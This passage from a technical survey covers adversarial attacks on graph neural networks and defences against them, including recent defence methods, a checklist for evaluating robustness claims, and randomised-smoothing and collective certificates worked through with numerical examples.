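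Adversarial training is practical on fairly large graphs. On ogbn-arxiv, it took about ten seconds per pass through the training graph and needed less than 20 GB of memory, whereas Xu and colleagues' version would have needed several terabytes.

### Defences from 2025 and 2026

*Backdoor or Manipulation?* (Feng, Ma and Dai, 2025) proposes RGMoE, a single mixture-of-experts defence against edge changes, injected nodes and backdoors. Its largest version has 48 small GNNs, called experts, and a router, also a GNN, that picks eight of them for each node. The hope is that a false edge will mislead some experts but not others.

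In an ordinary mixture of experts, about 20% of the experts resisted a backdoor attack, but the router sent fewer than 20% of the affected nodes to them. Feng and colleagues made two changes. First, they estimate how much each neighbour contributes to a node's representation in each expert, and penalise experts that rely on the same neighbours. Second, they flag nodes on which the experts disagree unusually strongly, and train the router on the experts' average prediction for those nodes, which makes it less confident in its original choice.

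RGMoE works very well against backdoors when it has enough experts. On Cora, the UGBA attack made a GCN give the attacker's chosen class to 98.7% of the nodes carrying the trigger, compared with 5.7% for RIGBD, a specialised backdoor defence, and 1.5% for RGMoE. Another backdoor attack succeeded more than 25% of the time on three datasets when RGMoE had 12 experts, but almost never when it had 48.

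Its results against the other attacks are more mixed. The table gives accuracy when PRBCD changed 10% of the edges or TDGIA injected nodes.

| | GCN, clean | GCN, attacked | Best other defence | RGMoE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRBCD, ogbn-arxiv | 64.5% | 34.5% | 37.6% | 39.9% |
| PRBCD, Flickr | 44.2% | 38.0% | 43.5% | 50.2% |
| TDGIA, ogbn-arxiv | 62.3% | 58.8% | 61.8% | 63.3% |
| TDGIA, Flickr | 44.2% | 43.2% | 49.2% | 49.6% |

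On ogbn-arxiv, PRBCD lowered the GCN's accuracy by 30 points, and RGMoE recovered only about five of them. On Flickr, RGMoE was more accurate under attack than the GCN was on clean data, so it is probably a better classifier for that dataset, and some of its advantage may be unrelated to robustness.

The main experiments include no attack designed against the experts or the router. An adaptive attacker could look for edges that mislead most of the experts in the same way, leaving little disagreement for the router to learn from. The rule for flagging nodes can also fail when many nodes are affected. It flags a node if its disagreement is more than one standard deviation above the mean. Suppose clean nodes have a disagreement of 1 and affected nodes have 5. If 10% of the nodes are affected, the threshold is 2.6 and the rule flags them all. If half are affected, the mean is 3 and the standard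 deviation is 2, so the threshold is 5 and the rule flags none. A backdoor that poisons a few per cent of the nodes won't cause this problem, but a global edge attack might.

*RGDM* (2026) reports an adaptive test. The defence uses a diffusion model, which generates data by removing noise step by step, to create extra graph structure for training. In the main experiments, the attack comes before the defence. In the adaptive test, the attacker knows the defence and runs Metattack on the final graph, which already includes the extra structure. RGDM still improved the robustness of SG-GSR, the GNN it was protecting.

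This is better evidence than a fixed attack, but a real attacker would change the original graph and have to predict how the diffusion model would respond. *RGDM* acknowledges that knowing the diffusion model is not the same as computing gradients through all its random steps. It claims robustness only to the tested attacks at one budget.

Other recent defences clean the graph before classification. Lee and Park (2026), in *Self-supervised Adversarial Purification for Graph Neural Networks*, train a separate network to repair the graph in several steps, so that the classifier doesn't have to balance accuracy against robustness. *Kernel-Complexity Edge Sanitization for Training-Free Defense against Structural Graph Attacks* (2026) scores each edge by how much it affects a theoretical bound on the GNN's error, and removes suspicious edges without any training. Both methods work with almost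 any GNN. Because the cleaning happens before the GNN, an attack on the GNN alone is a fixed attack, whatever optimiser it uses. An adaptive attack has to include the cleaning step, either by restricting the search to edges that the scoring would keep or by replacing the repair step with a smoother function, as with SVD-GCN.

*GJDNet* (2026) reports stable accuracy on Cora as Nettack makes more changes, while the accuracy of a GCN with the Jaccard filter drops sharply after two changes. Nettack picks its changes with a linear GCN, so this result is weak evidence of how accurate GJDNet would be against an attacker who knows it. The paper's global test uses Min-Max, which alternates between changing edges and retraining. According to Mujkanovic and colleagues, this approach is even weaker than transferring an ordinary evasion attack. Even so, an older defence, SimPGCN, beat GJDNet on Pubmed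 when the attacker changed 10% or more of the edges.

*GPromptShield* (2026) attributes the repeated failures to defences that rely on one hand-picked property of false edges, such as low similarity, because an attacker can easily add edges that lack it. It describes a detector that instead learns from examples of adversarial edges. Such a detector may be harder to evade, but an attacker can add its score to the attack loss, so it needs an adaptive test as much as any filter does.

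### A checklist for robustness claims

1. **Is there an undefended model for comparison?** It should be a GCN tuned with the same care as the defence. The comparison should also include a network that ignores edges, since a defence that scores below it is worse than having no graph at all.

2. **Did the testers use several optimisers?** Only the lowest accuracy at each budget counts, and for poisoning at least one search should account for retraining. The results should also include the variation between runs, which can be enormous. In one setting of the benchmark by Ngo and colleagues, PGD made GRAND misclassify 18.5% of the targets, with a standard deviation of 16.2 points.

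3. **Did the attack include the defence?** A paper that says only "we used PGD" has often run PGD on a GCN and transferred the result. The testers should explain which parts of the defence the search covered and what they did about missing or unstable gradients. If a fixed attack does more damage than the adaptive one, the adaptive one needs more work.

4. **Does the data split fit the attack?** For evasion, the test nodes should stay out of the training graph. For poisoning, the testers should alter the graph first and train the defended model on the result, including any cleaning.

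5. **What happens to accuracy on clean data?** A model can become robust by ignoring its edges. A large loss of clean accuracy isn't an unavoidable price, at least among the defences that Mujkanovic and colleagues tested, where the more accurate models also tended to be more robust.

6. **What does the defence cost?** The Jaccard filter takes seconds. Experiments with ProGNN or GRAND can take several days on a GPU even for graphs of about 2,500 nodes, and ProGNN learns a weight for every pair of nodes, so its memory use grows with the square of the graph's size. A defence tested only on Cora may be impossible to run on the owner's graph.

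## Proving that no attack within a budget succeeds

A failed attack shows only that one search found nothing, and a later search may do better, as happened with SVD-GCN. A certificate proves that no change within a stated budget alters a given prediction, whatever search the attacker uses.

Papers report certificates in two ways. The certified ratio is the share of nodes whose predictions provably stay the same. Certified accuracy counts only the nodes whose predictions are also correct. A model that puts every node in the same class has a certified ratio of 100%, so certified accuracy is usually the more informative number.

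Early certificates for GNNs relied on the equations of a particular architecture, such as the GCN. Most newer certificates use randomised smoothing, which needs only the model's outputs, so it works with any GNN.

### Randomised smoothing with one changed edge

Bojchevski, Klicpera and Günnemann (2020), in *Efficient Robustness Certificates for Discrete Data*, describe the method for graphs. In its simplest form it has four steps:

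1. Make many copies of the graph and, in each copy, flip every pair of nodes at random with a fixed probability.
2. Run the GNN on every copy and record the class it gives to the target node.
3. Return the class with the most votes. This majority vote is the smoothed classifier, and the certificate applies to it, not to the original GNN.
4. Calculate the lowest share of the votes that the winning class could have after the attacker's changes.

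The last step works because the original graph and the altered graph can produce the same noisy copies, only with different probabilities. Suppose the attacker changes one edge and the flip probability is 0.2. The noise treats all other pairs identically in both graphs, so only the changed pair matters:

| Changed pair in the noisy copy | Probability, starting from the original graph | Probability, starting from the altered graph |
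|---|---|---|
| Same as in the original graph | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Same as in the altered graph | 0.2 | 0.8 |

Suppose a class wins 90% of the votes on the original graph. Nobody knows which copies voted for it, so the calculation assumes the arrangement that helps the attacker most. In that arrangement, the class wins every copy in the top row, which accounts for 80% of the votes before the attack but only 20% after it. The other 10% come from the bottom row, whose copies become four times as likely. The worst case is therefore

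$$0.2 + 0.1 \times \frac{0.8}{0.2} = 0.6$$

The class keeps more than half of the votes, so no change to a single edge can alter the prediction. This certificate requires the class to start with more than 87.5% of the votes. With only 85%, its worst-case share would be $0.2 + 0.05 \times 4 = 0.4$, and there would be no certificate.

When an attack changes several edges, the calculation groups the copies by how many of the changed pairs the noise has flipped. It then fills the groups in the same order, starting with those that become rarest after the attack. Bojchevski and colleagues showed that $r$ changes give only $r + 1$ groups, however large the graph is. In an earlier method, the number of groups could grow with the fourth power of the number of nodes. The table shows the share of votes a class must exceed for a certificate.

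| Flip probability | 1 changed edge | 2 changed edges | 3 changed edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 87.5% | 96.9% | 99.2% |
| 0.4 | 66.7% | 70.0% | 74.7% |

With more noise, a given majority proves robustness against a larger attack budget, but a large majority is harder to get because the GNN has to classify the target in a badly damaged graph.

The true share of votes can only be estimated from a sample, so the method uses a lower confidence bound instead of the observed share. If 90 of 100 copies vote for a class, the bound at 99% confidence is about 81%, which is too low for a certificate at a flip probability of 0.2. With 9,000 votes from 10,000 copies, the bound is 89.3%, which is enough to certify the node against one changed edge. Each certificate still has up to a 1% chance of being wrong, so an owner who certifies 1,000 nodes should allow for about ten mistakes.

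### Why sparse graphs need two flip probabilities

Even a small flip probability ruins a typical graph, because it has far more missing edges than existing ones. Bojchevski and colleagues calculate that flipping 1% of the node pairs in Cora-ML gives each paper about 28 random neighbours, compared with about six real ones.

They therefore use one probability for adding an edge, $p_+$, and another for deleting one, $p_-$. In one experiment on Cora-ML, $p_+$ was 0.00002 and $p_-$ was 0.4, so an average copy gained about 79 false edges and lost 40% of the graph's 7,981 real edges. *Hierarchical Randomized Smoothing* (2023) uses the same two probabilities, but applies the noise only to a random selection of nodes.

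The same problem affects word lists. An average paper in Cora-ML contains about 51 of the 2,879 words in the vocabulary, so adding each missing word with a probability of 10% gives it about 283 random words. The table shows the average number of word changes that a GCN's certificates covered.

| Probability of adding a word | Probability of deleting a word | Deletions covered | Additions covered |
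|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 2.03 | 2.03 |
| 1% | 60% | 9.99 | 3.38 |
| 1% | 80% | 12.65 | 4.94 |

Separate probabilities helped even more with edges, but Bojchevski and colleagues still concluded that none of the three GNNs they tested was really robust to changes in the graph. Robustness to added edges was the hardest to certify, which is unfortunate because most attackers find it easier to add edges than to delete them.

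Noise that only deletes edges gives much better certificates against deletion, and Bojchevski and colleagues argue that these certificates are also useful against added edges. If an attacker has already added false edges, the clean graph is the current graph with those edges deleted. A certificate against that many deletions therefore shows that the model would make the same prediction on the unseen clean graph. It does not cover the false edges' effect on training.

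### Certified accuracy against edge changes

*Certified Robustness of Graph Neural Networks against Adversarial Structural Perturbation* (Wang, Jia and colleagues, 2021) used a single flip probability and proved that no better guarantee is possible with that noise without assumptions about the GNN. On Cora, a smoothed GCN had a certified accuracy of 55% against 5 changed edges, 50% against 10 and 49% against 15.

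This result was notable at the time, but it is weak evidence of how well a model can use edges safely. The experiment tested 100 papers, and the attacker could change only the target's own links. The default flip probability of 0.3 gives a target about 800 false neighbours in every copy. The smoothed GCN therefore probably relied mostly on the paper's words, which would also explain why certified accuracy hardly fell between 10 and 15 changes.

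A network that ignores edges is a useful baseline for the smoothed GCN, because edge changes can't affect it and its certified accuracy equals its ordinary accuracy. Kipf and Welling's version scored 55.1% on Cora. There is no sign that the smoothed GCN did better, although the test papers differ and a sample of 100 leaves an uncertainty of several points. Wang and colleagues show that in the extreme case, with a flip probability of 0.5, the copies are pure noise and certified accuracy is the same at every budget.

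*AuditVotes*, by Lai, Zhu and colleagues (2025), addresses this loss of accuracy with two additions to smoothing. It cleans each noisy copy before the GNN classifies it, and it counts only the votes in which the GNN was confident. The proof still holds with cleaning because it makes no assumptions about the classifier, and the cleaning step can be treated as part of the classifier.

Discarding unconfident votes can help. Suppose one edge is changed, the flip probability is 0.2, and a class wins by 70% to 30%. In the worst case, its share falls to 17.5% and its rival's rises to 82.5%. Now suppose that most of the rival's votes were unconfident, and that after filtering the class has 50% of all copies, the rival has 2%, and the rest don't count. The worst case for the class is then 12.5% and the best case for the rival is 8%, so the class still wins because the remaining votes agree more, even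 though there are fewer of them.

On Citeseer, *AuditVotes* raised certified accuracy against 20 inserted edges from 14.7% with ordinary smoothing to 72.6%. Undefended GCNs had about the same accuracy on clean Citeseer in several of the experiments described earlier, though the data splits differ. The result should again be compared with that of a network that uses no edges. If the cleaning step judges edges by the papers' words, much of the robustness comes from words that the attacker isn't allowed to change, and the guarantee would not cover an attacker who could also edit text.

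### Certificates against injected nodes

An injected node can have any features, so a certificate has to limit how often its messages arrive. Lai, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Node-aware Bi-smoothing*, do this by deleting nodes as well as edges at random. If the method deletes each edge with probability $p_e$ and each node with probability $p_n$, a message along one edge gets through with probability

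$$s = (1 - p_e)(1 - p_n)$$

and a message along two edges with probability $s^2$. Lai, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Certified Robustness against Graph Injection Attacks*, use this to limit the chance that a two-layer GNN receives any message from an injected node:

$$\Pr(\text{at least one message arrives}) \leq 1 - (1-s)^a (1-s^2)^b$$

where $a$ is the number of direct links from injected nodes to the target and $b$ is the number of two-step paths. The proof assumes that a single such message always changes the GNN's answer. The attack can then take at most this share of the votes from the winning class and give the same share to the runner-up, so the prediction is safe if the limit is less than half of the winner's lead.

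With $p_e = 0.9$ and $p_n = 0.8$, $s$ is 0.02. If a class wins the vote by 90% to 10%, half of its lead is 0.4, and the prediction is certified against up to 25 direct links when there are no two-step paths. A unanimous vote raises this limit only to 34. An attacker with 50 new nodes could link them all to one target, so no prediction can be certified on its own.

But the attacker can't use all 50 nodes against every target at once. If each new node may have four edges, the attacker has 200 edges in total. If it takes 26 direct edges to threaten one target, the attacker can threaten at most seven. A collective certificate uses this limit by considering all the targets together and calculating the maximum number that a single altered graph could threaten.

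Finding that maximum exactly is NP-hard, because the attacker must either use an edge fully or not at all. Lai, Pan and colleagues allow fractional edges, which turns the task into a linear programme that a standard solver can handle. Allowing fractions can't lower the maximum, so the result is an upper bound on the true number of threatened targets. It therefore doesn't need rounding back to whole edges, as it would in an attack.

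The table shows the certified ratio on a version of Citeseer with 2,110 papers, using the deletion probabilities above and at most four edges per new node. The targets were 100 correctly classified papers, and the results are averages over five random selections.

| Injected nodes | Each target separately | All targets together |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100% | 97.0% |
| 50 | 0% | 93.0% |
| 100 | 0% | 86.2% |
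| 140 | 0% | 81.2% |

The collective result for 50 nodes matches the rough calculation of seven threatened targets. At 20 nodes, the separate certificates give a higher result because the fractional edges make the collective one slightly too low. An owner can compute both from the same votes and use whichever is higher. The linear programme for 140 nodes takes about a minute to solve.

The noise blocks genuine neighbours as effectively as injected ones, so these percentages don't mean that the model uses its edges safely 81% of the time. A paper with four real neighbours gets no direct message from any of them in about 92% of the copies. Lai, Pan and colleagues left out settings that were less accurate than a network without edges. However, that network would have a certified ratio of 100% in this test, so the smoothed model is worth using only if it is clearly more accurate.

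### Certificates against poisoning

The certificates above assume that the model's weights stay fixed. *Deterministic Certification of Graph Neural Networks against Graph Poisoning Attacks* (2025) introduces PGNNCert, which certifies models against attacks on the training data. It divides the training graph into pieces using a hash function, which is a fixed rule for assigning items to groups. It then trains a separate classifier on each group of pieces and takes a majority vote.

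The proof works by counting votes. Suppose there are 60 classifiers, 40 of which vote for one class and 20 for another, and each change to the training data can affect only one classifier. Nine changes can switch at most nine votes, which leaves the winner ahead by 31 to 29. A tenth could produce a tie. The guarantee involves no random sampling, so it has no chance of being wrong, unlike a smoothing certificate. It also covers changes to nodes, features and edges together. However, each classifier learns from only part of the data, which is a serious drawback when a graph has as few labels as Cora.

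In their study of poisoning attacks on GNNs with language-model features, Ma and colleagues applied randomised smoothing to models already poisoned by a heavy Metattack, using 10,000 noisy copies and 95% confidence. A certificate of this kind shows that further changes to the graph won't alter a prediction, but the poisoning may already have made the prediction wrong.

### Why graph matching is harder to certify

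A graph matching model takes two inputs, and an attacker may change either or both. It can also have far more possible outputs than a classifier. Cora has seven classes, but ten keypoints can be paired with ten others in 3,628,800 ways. A majority vote over that many possible answers may have no clear winner.

Suppose each of ten keypoints is matched correctly in 90% of the noisy copies, and the errors are independent. All ten pairs are correct in only 35% of the copies, so the right matching doesn't have a majority. At least eight pairs are correct in 93% of the copies. Proving that the answer stays close to the original matching is therefore much easier than proving that it stays identical.

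CR-OSRS (KDD 2024) takes this approach for matching keypoints between photographs. It groups possible matchings by similarity instead of treating each one as a separate class. It also draws the noise for both images from a joint normal distribution that reflects the relationships among the keypoints, because independent noise would distort their layout and make matching less accurate. It then searches for the noise distribution that gives the best combination of accuracy and guaranteed range.

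The guarantee is limited, because if it allows two of ten pairs to change, an attacker may still be able to swap a dog's left and right ears. But the approach suits the abrupt edge switches that gradient attacks on matchers have trouble finding. If the matcher rebuilds the triangulation for every noisy copy, the votes already include the effects of those switches, and the proof needs no gradient.

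### What to check before relying on a certificate

The main drawback of smoothing is that it can lower accuracy on clean data. *Key Principles of Graph Machine Learning* notes that the regions where a smoothed classifier predicts each class can shrink or drift as the noise increases. In Bojchevski and colleagues' experiments, random changes to words improved a GCN's accuracy, much as dropping random inputs during training can, but random changes to edges reduced it. A paper that reports certified accuracy should also give the clean accuracy of the same smoothed model.

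Sampling takes time, even though each noisy copy of the graph provides a vote for every node. Bojchevski and colleagues used a million copies, and certifying all the test papers in Cora-ML took less than 25 minutes. That is acceptable for a fixed citation network, but a fraud detector that receives new claims all day would have to repeat the vote each time. The certificate applies only to the result of the vote, so an owner who deploys the original GNN to save time has no certificate.

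The budgets are also small compared with those of many attacks. A 5% global budget on Cora allows 264 edge changes, while these edge certificates cover only 15 or 20. But for a single paper with about four edges, 15 changes is so many that a certificate may prove over-robustness.

A certificate covers only the kinds of changes included in its proof. A certificate for 20 new edges between existing nodes doesn't cover one new node with 20 edges, and neither certificate would cover a rewritten abstract unless its proof also included changes to features. A certificate also applies only to the graph that produced the votes, so EvA could reduce the number of certified nodes by changing the graph before certification.
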